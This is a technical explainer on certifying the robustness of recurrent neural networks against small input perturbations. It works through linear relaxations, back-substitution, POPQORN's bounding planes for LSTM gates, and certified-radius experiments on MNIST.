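# Verifying recurrent neural networks with linear bounds and back-substitution

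## Recurrent classifiers, robustness and linear bounds

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one piece at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. The vector holds what the network has kept from earlier pieces, and each step's computation depends on both this vector and the new piece. Engineers have used RNNs to classify speech, text, pen strokes and motion-sensor recordings. A recurrent classifier reads the whole sequence, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

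Small changes to the input can flip a recurrent classifier's prediction. An attacker can search for such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, which may be too slight for a person to notice. Testing can find these perturbations but cannot prove that none exist. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that, for a given network, input and perturbation size, no perturbation of that size changes the prediction. The verifiers described here replace each nonlinear operation in the network with linear bounds, then chain those bounds from the output back to the input. The technique was developed for feedforward networks, where data pass once through a fixed stack of layers, and most of it also applies to recurrent networks.

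### The networks and their unrolling

Write $x^{(k)}$ for the frame, the piece of input that the network reads at time step $k$. It might be a slice of an image, a few milliseconds of sound or the vector that stands for a word. The simplest recurrent network, the vanilla RNN, carries one vector, the hidden state $a^{(k)}$:

$$a^{(k)} = \varphi\left(W^{aa}a^{(k-1)} + W^{ax}x^{(k)} + b^{a}\right), \qquad F(X) = W^{Fa}a^{(m)} + b^{F}$$

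Here $X$ is the whole sequence of $m$ frames, and $F_j(X)$ is the score of class $j$. Training fixes the weight matrices $W$ and the bias vectors $b$. The activation function $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately and is usually tanh or ReLU, where ReLU$(y) = \max(0, y)$. The expression inside the brackets is the pre-activation.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors, a hidden state $a^{(k)}$ and a cell state $c^{(k)}$. It first computes four gates from the new frame and the old hidden state:

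$$\begin{aligned}
i^{(k)} &= \sigma(W^{ix}x^{(k)} + W^{ia}a^{(k-1)} + b^{i}) \\
f^{(k)} &= \sigma(W^{fx}x^{(k)} + W^{fa}a^{(k-1)} + b^{f}) \\
o^{(k)} &= \sigma(W^{ox}x^{(k)} + W^{oa}a^{(k-1)} + b^{o}) \\
g^{(k)} &= \tanh(W^{gx}x^{(k)} + W^{ga}a^{(k-1)} + b^{g})
\end{aligned}$$

It then updates the two states:

$$c^{(k)} = f^{(k)} \odot c^{(k-1)} + i^{(k)} \odot g^{(k)}, \qquad a^{(k)} = o^{(k)} \odot \tanh(c^{(k)})$$

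Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-y})$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Since a sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, the forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i$ sets how much new information is added, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the result passes to the hidden state. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) also has gates but has no cell state separate from its hidden state.

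For a sequence of known length the loop disappears. Substituting the first step of a vanilla RNN into the second gives, for two frames,

$$F(X) = W^{Fa}\,\varphi\Big(W^{aa}\,\varphi\big(W^{aa}a^{(0)} + W^{ax}x^{(1)} + b^{a}\big) + W^{ax}x^{(2)} + b^{a}\Big) + b^{F}$$

where $a^{(0)}$ is a constant starting state. This is unrolling. The result is a feedforward network with one copy of the cell per time step, and a proof about it holds for sequences of that length only. The word "layer" needs care here. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, the first work to give recurrent networks robustness guarantees of this kind, use it for the copies, so their 14-layer network is one cell that reads 14 frames. In Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, layers are separate LSTMs stacked on top of each other.

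### Robustness over a ball

Take a sequence $X_0$ that the network assigns to class $j$, and a radius $\varepsilon$. The network is locally robust at $X_0$ if

$$F_j(X) - F_i(X) > 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } i \text{ and every } X \text{ with } \|x^{(k)} - x_0^{(k)}\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } k.$$

The difference on the left is the margin. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of a change. With $p = \infty$, no entry of a frame may change by more than $\varepsilon$; with $p = 2$, the limit applies to Euclidean distance, and with $p = 1$, to the sum of the absolute changes. The certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which a verifier finds a proof. Because the bounds change with $\varepsilon$, no formula gives this radius directly, so verifiers find it by binary search, raising $\varepsilon$ after a successful proof and lowering it after a failed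 one. Other papers fix $\varepsilon$ and report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs proved robust. Ryou and colleagues compute this share only over inputs that the network classifies correctly before any change, which gives a higher percentage than computing it over the whole test set.

The definition above lets an attacker change all frames at once, but a weaker attacker may be able to change only one. Ko and colleagues studied both cases. For images of handwritten digits cut into slices, they allowed every slice to change. For pen strokes and English questions, they computed a separate radius for each point or word, which also shows which parts of the sequence the prediction is most sensitive to. Ryou and colleagues used the same one-frame setup to compare results, but consider it more natural to assume that an attacker can perturb the entire input.

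Radii from the two settings should not be compared. An attacker who can change every frame can also change just one, so the true one-frame radius is at least as large as the true all-frame radius. Unless $p = \infty$, the all-frame $\varepsilon$ is also smaller than the total change it allows. Moving $m$ frames by $\varepsilon$ each moves the whole sequence by $m^{1/p}\varepsilon$, which is $2\varepsilon$ for four frames and $p = 2$.

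### What a failed proof means

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case, either with a proof or with a real input that changes the prediction. Verifiers based on linear bounds are sound but incomplete. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball, plus some it cannot. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in that set, the network is robust. Otherwise, the verifier cannot determine whether the network can produce the outputs where the correct class doesn't score highest, or whether they come only from the approximation. The verifier should then answer "unknown", as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) put it in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, a paper that applies these methods to wireless image transmission.

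Only an actual misclassified input shows that an attack exists; a failed proof does not. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, and a certified radius gives a lower limit. There is no agreed name for a robust input that the verifier fails to certify. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, call it a false positive, while Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, call it a false negative.

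Researchers accept incompleteness because it saves computing time. Finding the smallest harmful perturbation for a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast in the worst case. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, a complete verifier, can need several hours for one input to a network with 300 neurons. Their incomplete method, CROWN, computed a certified lower limit on the size of that perturbation for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

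A verifier proven sound for real numbers can still be unsound in practice because computers round. DeepZ, the 2018 verifier by Singh and colleagues, preserves soundness by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The rules inside a verifier can also contain mistakes, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) is about checking those rules by machine.

### Intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly

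The least computationally demanding way to enclose a network's outputs is to keep one interval per neuron. For a layer $z = Wx + b$, the largest value of $z$ comes from pairing each positive weight with the upper end of its input's interval and each negative weight with the lower end. The smallest value comes from the reverse. An increasing function such as ReLU or tanh maps the two ends of an interval to the two ends of the next. Intervals drop every relation between neurons, which makes the bounds loose. If $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in $[-2, 2]$, although it is always 0. In a deep network, this looseness compounds until the bounds are useless.

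Zonotopes keep some of those relations. Each variable becomes a linear expression $\alpha_0 + \alpha_1\eta_1 + \dots + \alpha_r\eta_r$ in noise symbols $\eta_i$, each ranging over $[-1, 1]$. Different variables can share a symbol, and $x - x$ cancels to 0. Matrix multiplications and additions are exact, but nonlinear operations have to be approximated. The verifier encloses the curve between two parallel lines and adds a new noise symbol for the width of the band. DeepZ works this way, with formulas for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh that minimize the band's area.

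For every neuron, DeepPoly stores numeric lower and upper bounds, plus a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. The two linear bounds need not be parallel, which gives it more freedom than a zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) counts it among the most widely used certifiers of its type. DeepPoly deliberately keeps only one linear bound per side, because if each neuron had two lower bounds, an expression with ten positive coefficients would have $2^{10}$ possible lower bounds after one substitution. CROWN uses the same idea, written as matrix products.

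### Linear bounds for ReLU and tanh

A linear relaxation holds only over a range, so the verifier must first know that the pre-activation $y$ satisfies $l \le y \le u$. For ReLU, two cases need no approximation. If $l \ge 0$ the output equals $y$, and if $u \le 0$ it equals 0. When the range straddles zero,

$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(y - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

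The upper line joins the two ends of the curve and is the tightest linear upper bound. The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen. DeepPoly and CROWN use $\alpha = 1$ when $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ when it is smaller, since this minimises the area between the lines. Lin and Hong use $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, which makes the lines parallel. α-CROWN, a later method that Le and colleagues extend, tunes every $\alpha$ by gradient descent on the final bound.

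Tanh is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. If the whole input range $[l, u]$ lies to the right of zero, the chord between the end points is a valid lower bound and any tangent is a valid upper bound. If it lies to the left, the chord is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. When the range straddles zero, CROWN draws its upper line through the left end point of the curve and tangent to the curve at a point right of zero, and its lower line through the right end point and tangent at a point left of zero. If a tangent point would fall outside the range, CROWN uses the chord instead. DeepPoly uses a simpler rule, giving both lines the smaller of the slopes $\tanh'(l)$ and $\tanh'(u)$ and drawing the upper line through the right end point and the lower line through the left.

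The difference can be large. On the range $[-1, 1]$, DeepPoly's two lines have slope 0.42 and a relaxation gap (the distance between them) of 0.68, while CROWN's have slope 0.82 and a gap of 0.11. DeepPoly's lines are looser, but they never leave the interval from $\tanh(l)$ to $\tanh(u)$. DeepPoly's design requires this so that the linear bounds agree with the stored interval. CROWN's upper line does leave the interval, reaching 0.87 at $y = 1$, where tanh is only 0.76.

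### Back-substitution with numbers

To find an upper bound on an expression $\sum_j w_j x_j$, where each $x_j$ has its own linear bounds, the verifier replaces $x_j$ with its upper bound if $w_j$ is positive and with its lower bound if $w_j$ is negative. The sign matters because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For a lower bound, the choices swap. The verifier then collects terms, moves back one layer and repeats until only inputs remain.

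What is left is a linear function $A \cdot x + b$ of the input, and its largest value over a ball around $x_0$ has a closed form:

$$\max_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon} (A \cdot x + b) = A \cdot x_0 + b + \varepsilon \|A\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The minimum has a minus sign before $\varepsilon$. The norm with subscript $q$ is the dual norm. For $p = \infty$ it is the sum of the absolute coefficients, since every input can change by $\varepsilon$ in its worst direction at once. For $p = 1$ it is the largest absolute coefficient, because the absolute changes can total at most $\varepsilon$ and the worst case applies all of that change to the input with the largest absolute coefficient. For $p = 2$ the dual norm is also Euclidean length.

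An example from the DeepPoly paper of Singh and colleagues is small enough to do by hand. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1, 1]$, which is a ball with centre 0, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $p = \infty$. The network computes

$$x_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad x_4 = x_1 - x_2, \quad x_5 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3), \quad x_6 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4), \quad x_7 = x_5 + x_6, \quad x_8 = x_5 - x_6.$$

Both $x_3$ and $x_4$ range over $[-2, 2]$, so the relaxation gives $0 \le x_5 \le 0.5x_3 + 1$ and $0 \le x_6 \le 0.5x_4 + 1$. For the upper bound of $x_7$ both coefficients are positive:

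$$x_7 \le 0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 2 = 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it uses only the upper bounds of 2 on $x_5$ and $x_6$, so it returns 4. The true maximum is 2, so back-substitution removes half of the excess, and the ReLU relaxations account for the rest. A zonotope with DeepZ's parallel lines gives $[-1, 3]$ for $x_7$, while DeepPoly gives $[0, 3]$. With a lower bound of $-1$, the next ReLU would need a relaxation, which DeepPoly's lower bound of 0 avoids.

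By the sign rule, the upper bound for the neuron $x_8$ uses the upper line for $x_5$ and the lower line, 0, for $x_6$. This gives $0.5x_3 + 1 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$, with maximum $1 + (0.5 + 0.5) = 2$. If the inputs ranged over a Euclidean ball of radius 1 instead, the maximum of the same line would be $1 + \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 1.71.

The network ends with two more ReLUs, $x_9 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_7)$ and $x_{10} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_8)$, and two class scores, $x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ and $x_{12} = x_{10}$. Bounding the scores separately gives $x_{11} \ge 1$ and $x_{12} \le 2$, which only shows that the margin $x_{11} - x_{12}$ is at least $-1$, so the proof fails. Writing the margin as a single expression gives $x_9 + 1$, because $x_{10}$ cancels. Since $x_9$ is never negative, the margin is at least 1 and the network is robust. A verifier gets this tighter bound with little extra computation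 by subtracting one row of the last weight matrix from another before it starts.

The verifier works through the layers from first to last, substituting backwards afresh at each one, because it needs the range of $x_3$ before it can draw lines for $x_5$, and the range of $x_8$ before it can draw lines for $x_{10}$. Zhang and colleagues give the total computational complexity of CROWN as $O(m^2n^3)$ for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons.

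### What recurrence changes

An unrolled network has one layer per time step, so by that formula, verifying a sequence twice as long takes about four times as much computation. Three other differences affect the bounds.

Back-substitution through a recurrent network reaches a new input frame at each time step, whereas in a feedforward network it reaches the input only once, at the end. It has to keep each frame's coefficients $A^{(k)}$ as it continues towards the start of the sequence, so the final bound contains $\varepsilon\|A^{(1)}\|_q + \dots + \varepsilon\|A^{(m)}\|_q$, with one term per frame. If the attacker can change only one frame, only that frame's term remains.

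Every backward step multiplies the coefficients by the same matrix $W^{aa}$ and by the slopes of the activation lines at that step. Error from early relaxations passes through all the later steps, so bounds tend to loosen as sequences grow. A neuron's pre-activation range differs from one time step to the next, so the verifier must compute separate lines for each copy of the neuron.

Finally, gates multiply two computed values. ReLU and tanh have one input each, so two lines can bound each function. A product such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ has two inputs and needs two bounding planes. According to Ryou and colleagues, no closed formula gives the best planes. An LSTM computes three such products per hidden unit at each time step, so even a small network with 32 hidden units and 14 frames has about 1,300 of them.

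## 2019: POPQORN carries linear bounds back through the time steps

By early 2019, verifiers based on linear bounds could handle most common kinds of feedforward network. Fast-Lin (2018) certified ReLU networks, CROWN extended its method to other activation functions, and CNN-Cert extended CROWN to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that CROWN's certified radius is 19% to 20% larger than Fast-Lin's, with less than twice the running time. POPQORN (Propagated-output Quantified Robustness for RNNs) belongs to the same line of work.

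None of the seven earlier certification methods that Ko and colleagues compared worked on recurrent networks. Those methods assumed that the whole input enters at the bottom layer, and they had no linear bounds for the products in LSTMs and GRUs. For recurrent networks, researchers had only attacks on text and speech models and CLEVER, a score that estimates the size of the smallest harmful perturbation but does not guarantee it.

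### Two frames, worked through

The vanilla RNN has no products, so it shows how to deal with the frames alone. Write $y^{(k)}$ for the pre-activation at time step $k$, and suppose for now that the verifier already knows pre-activation bounds $l^{(k)} \le y^{(k)} \le u^{(k)}$. For each hidden unit at each time step it can then draw two lines, here in the form of a slope times a shifted input:

$$\alpha_L(v + \delta_L) \;\le\; \varphi(v) \;\le\; \alpha_U(v + \delta_U) \qquad \text{for } l \le v \le u.$$

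With two frames, the score of class $j$ is

$$F_j(X) = W^{Fa}_{j,:}\,\varphi(y^{(2)}) + b^F_j,$$

where $W^{Fa}_{j,:}$ is row $j$ of the output matrix. For an upper bound, the verifier takes the upper or lower line of each hidden unit according to the sign of its weight in that row. Let $\lambda^{(2)}$ hold the chosen slopes and $\Delta^{(2)}$ the chosen shifts, and set $\Lambda^{(2)} = W^{Fa}_{j,:} \odot \lambda^{(2)}$. Then

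$$F_j(X) \le \Lambda^{(2)}\left(y^{(2)} + \Delta^{(2)}\right) + b^F_j.$$

The pre-activation is a linear function of the old hidden state and the new frame, so the verifier can write it out without any further loss:

$$F_j(X) \le \Lambda^{(2)}W^{aa}a^{(1)} + \Lambda^{(2)}W^{ax}x^{(2)} + \Lambda^{(2)}\left(b^a + \Delta^{(2)}\right) + b^F_j.$$

The second frame now has its final coefficients, $\Lambda^{(2)}W^{ax}$, and the rest of the calculation leaves them alone. The hidden state $a^{(1)}$ still needs replacing. Since $a^{(1)} = \varphi(y^{(1)})$, the expression has the same shape as the one at the start, with the row $\Lambda^{(2)}W^{aa}$ where $W^{Fa}_{j,:}$ used to be. The verifier therefore repeats the procedure, choosing lines by the signs in this new row. With $\Lambda^{(1)} = (\Lambda^{(2)}W^{aa}) \odot \lambda^{(1)}$, the result is

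$$F_j(X) \le \Lambda^{(1)}W^{aa}a^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{2}\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}x^{(k)} + \sum_{k=1}^{2}\Lambda^{(k)}\left(b^a + \Delta^{(k)}\right) + b^F_j.$$

Only the frames vary on the right-hand side. Each frame moves within its own ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0^{(k)}$, so the dual-norm formula applies to each one separately and gives a number that the score cannot exceed:

$$\gamma^U_j = \Lambda^{(1)}W^{aa}a^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}x_0^{(k)} + \varepsilon\,\|\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}\|_q\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{2}\Lambda^{(k)}\left(b^a + \Delta^{(k)}\right) + b^F_j.$$

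The lower bound $\gamma^L_j$ comes from the opposite choice of lines, with a minus sign before $\varepsilon$.

A network with a single hidden unit makes the recursion concrete. Let the activation be ReLU, every weight 1, and every bias and the starting state 0. Each frame is one number in $[-1, 1]$, and the score is $a^{(2)}$ itself. The first pre-activation is $x^{(1)}$, so $0 \le a^{(1)} \le \tfrac12(x^{(1)} + 1)$. The second is $a^{(1)} + x^{(2)}$, which these two lines place in $[-1, 2]$. On that range the upper line for ReLU is $\tfrac23(v + 1)$. Hence $\Lambda^{(2)} = \tfrac23$ and $\Lambda^{(1)} = \tfrac23 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$, and the bound is

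$$a^{(2)} \le \tfrac13 x^{(1)} + \tfrac23 x^{(2)} + 1 \le 2.$$

The network reaches 2 when both frames equal 1, so this upper bound is exact. The lower bound depends on the slope of the lower line at the second step. A slope of 0 gives 0, which is also exact. CROWN's rule sets the slope to 1 here, because 2 is larger than 1, and the bound drops to $-1$.

### Any number of frames

For $m$ frames the recursion starts at the last time step and runs to the first:

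$$\Lambda^{(m)} = W^{Fa}_{j,:} \odot \lambda^{(m)}, \qquad \Lambda^{(k)} = \left(\Lambda^{(k+1)}W^{aa}\right) \odot \lambda^{(k)} \quad \text{for } k = m-1, \dots, 1.$$

The bound has the same form as before, with sums over $m$ terms:

$$\gamma^U_j = \Lambda^{(1)}W^{aa}a^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}x_0^{(k)} + \varepsilon\,\|\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}\|_q + \Lambda^{(k)}\left(b^a + \Delta^{(k)}\right)\right) + b^F_j.$$

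Ko and colleagues use the same $\varepsilon$ for every frame, and they compare this to noise in a camera. The derivation works just as well with a separate $\varepsilon_k$ for each frame.

Once the lines are chosen, back-substitution adds no further looseness, as Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved for feedforward networks in *Fastened CROWN*. Suppose a verifier keeps one lower and one upper line per neuron and uses the same lines throughout. If it gave all these inequalities to a linear programming solver, which finds the best value of a linear function under linear constraints, the solver would take much longer and return the same bound. The argument also applies to an unrolled vanilla RNN, which is a feedforward network whose inputs arrive at different depths. A tighter bound therefore has to come from better lines, or from more than one line per side. Lyu and colleagues get better lines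 by letting each neuron under analysis use its own set of lines in the earlier layers and tuning these sets by optimization. They note that the same tuning could in theory tighten POPQORN's bounds.

### Why a product needs a plane

The three products in an LSTM cell take two forms. The forget gate times the old cell state has the form $\sigma(v)z$. The input gate times the candidate value $g$ and the output gate times the tanh of the new cell state both have the form $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$.

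The obvious shortcut is to bound each factor by its own line and multiply the lines. This fails because the product of two lines, $(pv + q)(rz + s)$, contains the term $pr\,vz$, so it is not linear. One more substitution turns it into a quadratic expression in the previous states, and the degree keeps growing with every time step. The choice of line also becomes unclear. Whether an upper bound on the product should use the upper or lower line for $\sigma(v)$ depends on the sign of the other factor, and that sign may change within the range. Back-substitution needs a bound that is linear in $v$ and $z$ together. The graph of such a bound is a plane:

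$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L z + \kappa_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)z \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U z + \kappa_U.$$

A pair of bounding planes always exists, because the product has a largest and a smallest value over any rectangle of possible values for $v$ and $z$, and horizontal planes at those heights are valid bounds. A bound that is linear in one variable and ignores the other is better, and a plane that tilts in both variables is better still. Ko and colleagues compare these three options for LSTMs.

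How much the tilt helps depends on the rectangle. For $\sigma(v)z$ with $v$ in $[-1, 1]$ and a cell state $z$ in $[1, 3]$, the constant bounds are 0.27 and 2.19, a relaxation gap of 1.92. The tightest lines in $z$ alone are $\sigma(-1)z$ and $\sigma(1)z$, or about $0.27z$ and $0.73z$, and their average gap over the rectangle is 0.92. The planes $0.3v + 0.33z + 0.1$ and $0.3v + 0.67z - 0.1$ are also valid, and their average gap is 0.48. A constant bound also contains neither $v$ nor $z$, so a verifier that uses it can no longer trace the product back to earlier frames, where terms might have cancelled.

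POPQORN finds each plane by solving a constrained optimization problem, using gradient descent to adjust the plane's three coefficients. The plane must stay on the correct side of the curved surface over the whole rectangle, which is hard to enforce because the constraint must hold at infinitely many points. Ryou and colleagues count six unknowns for a single lower plane under $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$: the three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point in the rectangle, and a Lagrange multiplier, the extra variable that enforces the constraint. They object that the search is slow and isn't guaranteed to converge or find the best plane. A valid plane that is far from the best only loosens the certificate, but one that cuts through the surface would invalidate the proof, so a verifier cannot treat the constraint as approximate.

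The same difficulty appears in *DiffRNN* (2020), which bounds the difference between the outputs of two networks. One way to do this is to join them into a single network and run POPQORN on it. On a small vanilla RNN with sigmoid units, this gives the interval $[-1.91, 1.93]$. *DiffRNN* instead bounds the differences between matching neurons directly. This requires linear bounds on $\sigma(x') - \sigma(x)$, which is again a function of two variables.

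### Back through one LSTM step

With planes available, the substitution follows the pattern of the vanilla RNN, but two vectors now travel backwards in place of one. Suppose that the verifier has worked back to time step $k$ and holds an upper bound of the form

$$s\,a^{(k)} + t\,c^{(k)} + \text{terms in later frames and constants}.$$

At the last time step, $s = W^{Fa}_{j,:}$ and $t = 0$. The pre-activations of the four gates at step $k$ are $y^i$, $y^f$, $y^g$ and $y^o$. The superscript on each plane coefficient indicates which product the plane bounds: $oc$ for output gate and cell state, $fc$ for forget gate and old cell state, and $ig$ for input gate and candidate.

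The hidden state goes first. Each entry of $a^{(k)}$ is $\sigma(y^o)\tanh(c^{(k)})$, and the verifier replaces it with its upper or lower plane according to the sign of the matching entry of $s$. This puts the coefficients $s \odot \alpha^{oc}$ on $y^o$ and adds $s \odot \beta^{oc}$ to whatever coefficients the cell state already had:

$$d = t + s \odot \beta^{oc}.$$

Next comes the cell state, which is the sum of the products $\sigma(y^f)c^{(k-1)}$ and $\sigma(y^i)\tanh(y^g)$. The signs in $d$ now decide between upper and lower planes, for both products. After this replacement the bound is linear in the four pre-activations and in $c^{(k-1)}$. Each pre-activation is in turn a linear function of $x^{(k)}$ and $a^{(k-1)}$, so the verifier writes it out exactly and collects terms. The coefficients for the previous time step are

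$$\begin{aligned}
s' &= (s \odot \alpha^{oc})W^{oa} + (d \odot \alpha^{fc})W^{fa} + (d \odot \alpha^{ig})W^{ia} + (d \odot \beta^{ig})W^{ga}, \\
t' &= d \odot \beta^{fc}.
\end{aligned}$$

The coefficients $A^{(k)}$ of the frame $x^{(k)}$ follow from the formula for $s'$ with the input matrices $W^{ox}$, $W^{fx}$, $W^{ix}$ and $W^{gx}$ in place of the recurrent ones. The verifier then repeats all this at step $k-1$ with $s'$ and $t'$. When it arrives at the start of the sequence, the bound is

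$$\gamma^U_j = s^{(0)}a^{(0)} + t^{(0)}c^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(A^{(k)}x_0^{(k)} + \varepsilon\,\|A^{(k)}\|_q\right) + \text{constants},$$

where $s^{(0)}$ and $t^{(0)}$ are the coefficients left on the two starting states. The constants gather the bias terms and the intercepts $\kappa$ of the planes, each multiplied by the coefficient of the product it came from. Ko and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for GRUs, without the cell-state term.

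Linear bounds are simpler to carry back through the cell state than through the hidden state. POPQORN gets the coefficients of $c^{(k-1)}$ without a weight matrix, by multiplying those of $c^{(k)}$ by $\beta^{fc}$, the slope of the forget-gate plane in the direction of the old cell state.

### From the first frame forwards, with a pass back each time

All of this assumes that the ranges of the pre-activations are known. As in a feedforward network, the verifier has to compute these ranges in order, from the first time step to the last.

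In a vanilla RNN, the first pre-activation is a linear function of the first frame, so the dual-norm formula gives its range. The verifier uses this range to draw the lines for step 1. To bound $y^{(2)}$, it treats each entry like an output score and substitutes back through step 1. It uses the resulting range to draw the lines for step 2, then bounds $y^{(3)}$ by substituting back through steps 2 and 1. It must repeat this process to the end of the sequence before it can bound the class scores.

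Count one substitution through one time step as a step-pass. Bounding $y^{(k)}$ takes $k - 1$ step-passes, and bounding the scores takes $m$. The total is

$$\left(0 + 1 + \dots + (m-1)\right) + m = \frac{m(m+1)}{2}.$$

Carrying the bounds back takes 10 passes through a time step for 4 frames, 28 for 7 frames and 105 for 14, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the length. A single forward sweep with interval arithmetic would need only one pass per time step, but it would give wider ranges, which would make every bounding line looser.

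The verifier handles each LSTM time step in two stages. First, it bounds the four gate pre-activations by substituting back to the input. It uses these bounds and the old cell state's range, known from the previous step, to fit the planes for the forget-gate and input-gate products. Second, it uses those planes to bound the new cell state, again by substituting back to the input, and then uses the resulting range to fit the planes for the output-gate product. Each step has more quantities to bound than in a vanilla RNN, but the number of step-passes still grows with the square of the sequence length. The number of planes, two for each product, grows linearly.

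### Searching for the certified radius

At a given $\varepsilon$, Ko and colleagues accept a proof if the lower bound of the correct class $j$ is at least as high as the upper bound of every rival, which makes the certified radius

$$\varepsilon_j = \max\,\varepsilon \quad \text{such that} \quad \gamma^L_j(\varepsilon) \ge \gamma^U_i(\varepsilon) \text{ for all } i \ne j.$$

POPQORN also defines a targeted radius, for an attacker who wants one particular wrong class, which keeps only the condition for that class. The general radius is the smallest of the targeted radii.

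POPQORN's binary search stops when the interval between the successful and failed values of $\varepsilon$ is narrower than a set tolerance, or after a set number of rounds. Every round has to recompute all the lines and planes, because a new $\varepsilon$ changes the range of every pre-activation. In an LSTM, each plane needs a new gradient-descent search.

A successful check at some $\varepsilon$ is a proof for that $\varepsilon$ and all smaller ones, since the smaller balls lie inside the larger one. An imperfect search may therefore miss a larger radius, but the reported radius is still valid as long as the check succeeded at that value.

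The condition above bounds the two scores separately. Starting the recursion with the row $W^{Fa}_{j,:} - W^{Fa}_{i,:}$ would bound the margin directly. With the same lines, this bound is never looser than the one from separate scores, and only the last pass changes because the pre-activation ranges stay the same.

### Twelve networks on sliced digits

For the main experiment, Ko and colleagues trained seven vanilla RNNs and five LSTMs on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The networks read each image as 4, 7 or 14 slices and had 32, 64 or 128 hidden units. The attacker could change every slice. For each network and for $p = \infty$, 2 and 1, Ko and colleagues report three averages: POPQORN's certified radius, a CLEVER estimate adapted to sequences, and the size of the perturbations found by an adapted version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest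 change that flips the prediction. These are the averages for the 4-slice networks with $p = 2$:

| Network | Hidden units | Certified radius | CLEVER estimate | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 32 | 0.203 | 0.886 | 1.377 |
| Vanilla RNN | 64 | 0.249 | 1.201 | 1.707 |
| Vanilla RNN | 128 | 0.282 | 1.470 | 2.167 |
| LSTM | 32 | 0.232 | 0.830 | 1.332 |
| LSTM | 64 | 0.245 | 1.095 | 1.689 |
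| LSTM | 128 | 0.249 | 1.323 | 1.938 |

The attack size is about six to eight times the certified radius. Wider networks have larger values in all three columns. At this sequence length, the certified radius with 64 units is about a seventh of the attack size for both vanilla RNNs and LSTMs, even though the LSTMs need planes where the vanilla RNNs need only lines. As sequences get longer, the certified radius shrinks much faster than the attack size.

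The CLEVER column shows why an estimate cannot replace a proof. The adapted score divides the margin at the original input by an estimate of how fast the margin can change, summed over the frames. That estimate comes from the network's gradients near the input, and if it misses the steepest place, the score is too high. CLEVER is supposed to approximate the smallest harmful perturbation, but for $p = 1$ its average score is larger than the average successful attack in five of the twelve networks. In the 14-slice vanilla RNN with 32 units, for instance, the average score is 1.93 and the average successful attack is 1.63. POPQORN's average for that network is 0.146.

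### Which pen strokes matter

The second dataset also consists of handwritten digits, but as pen movements, with each frame recording how far the pen has moved since the previous point. Ko and colleagues computed the one-frame radii for this dataset with $p = 2$. They call the frames with the smallest radii "sensitive strokes" and show heat maps for two digits.

In a "1", the starting point has a fairly large radius, which the paper takes to mean that where a stroke begins matters little for identifying the digit. Points late in the sequence have larger radii than earlier ones. The paper attributes this to the data recording movements, so that changing one displacement shifts everything drawn after it and late changes affect less of the shape. In a "4", two points have small radii, one near the end of the first stroke and one near the start of the second, and both strongly influence the overall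 shape.

The method could also produce part of the trend towards larger radii at the end. If only frame $t$ can change, all states before step $t$ are constants and need no relaxation. A change to the last frame passes through the relaxations of one time step, while a change to the first frame passes through those of every step. Certificates for early frames are therefore likely to be looser, even in a network that is equally sensitive to all frames. The heat maps show only certified radii, so they cannot separate the two causes, but attacks on single frames could. The large radius at the start of the "1" is harder to attribute to loose bounds, because changes to that frame pass through the most relaxations.

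### Running time

The LSTM bounds were slow to compute. On a server with 16 NVIDIA Tesla K80 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about 4 hours to process 1,000 samples for LSTMs with 4 frames and about a day for LSTMs with 14. That is roughly 4 processor-minutes per sample with 4 frames and 23 with 14. Everything apart from the LSTMs took about 10 hours on a single NVIDIA TITAN X card.

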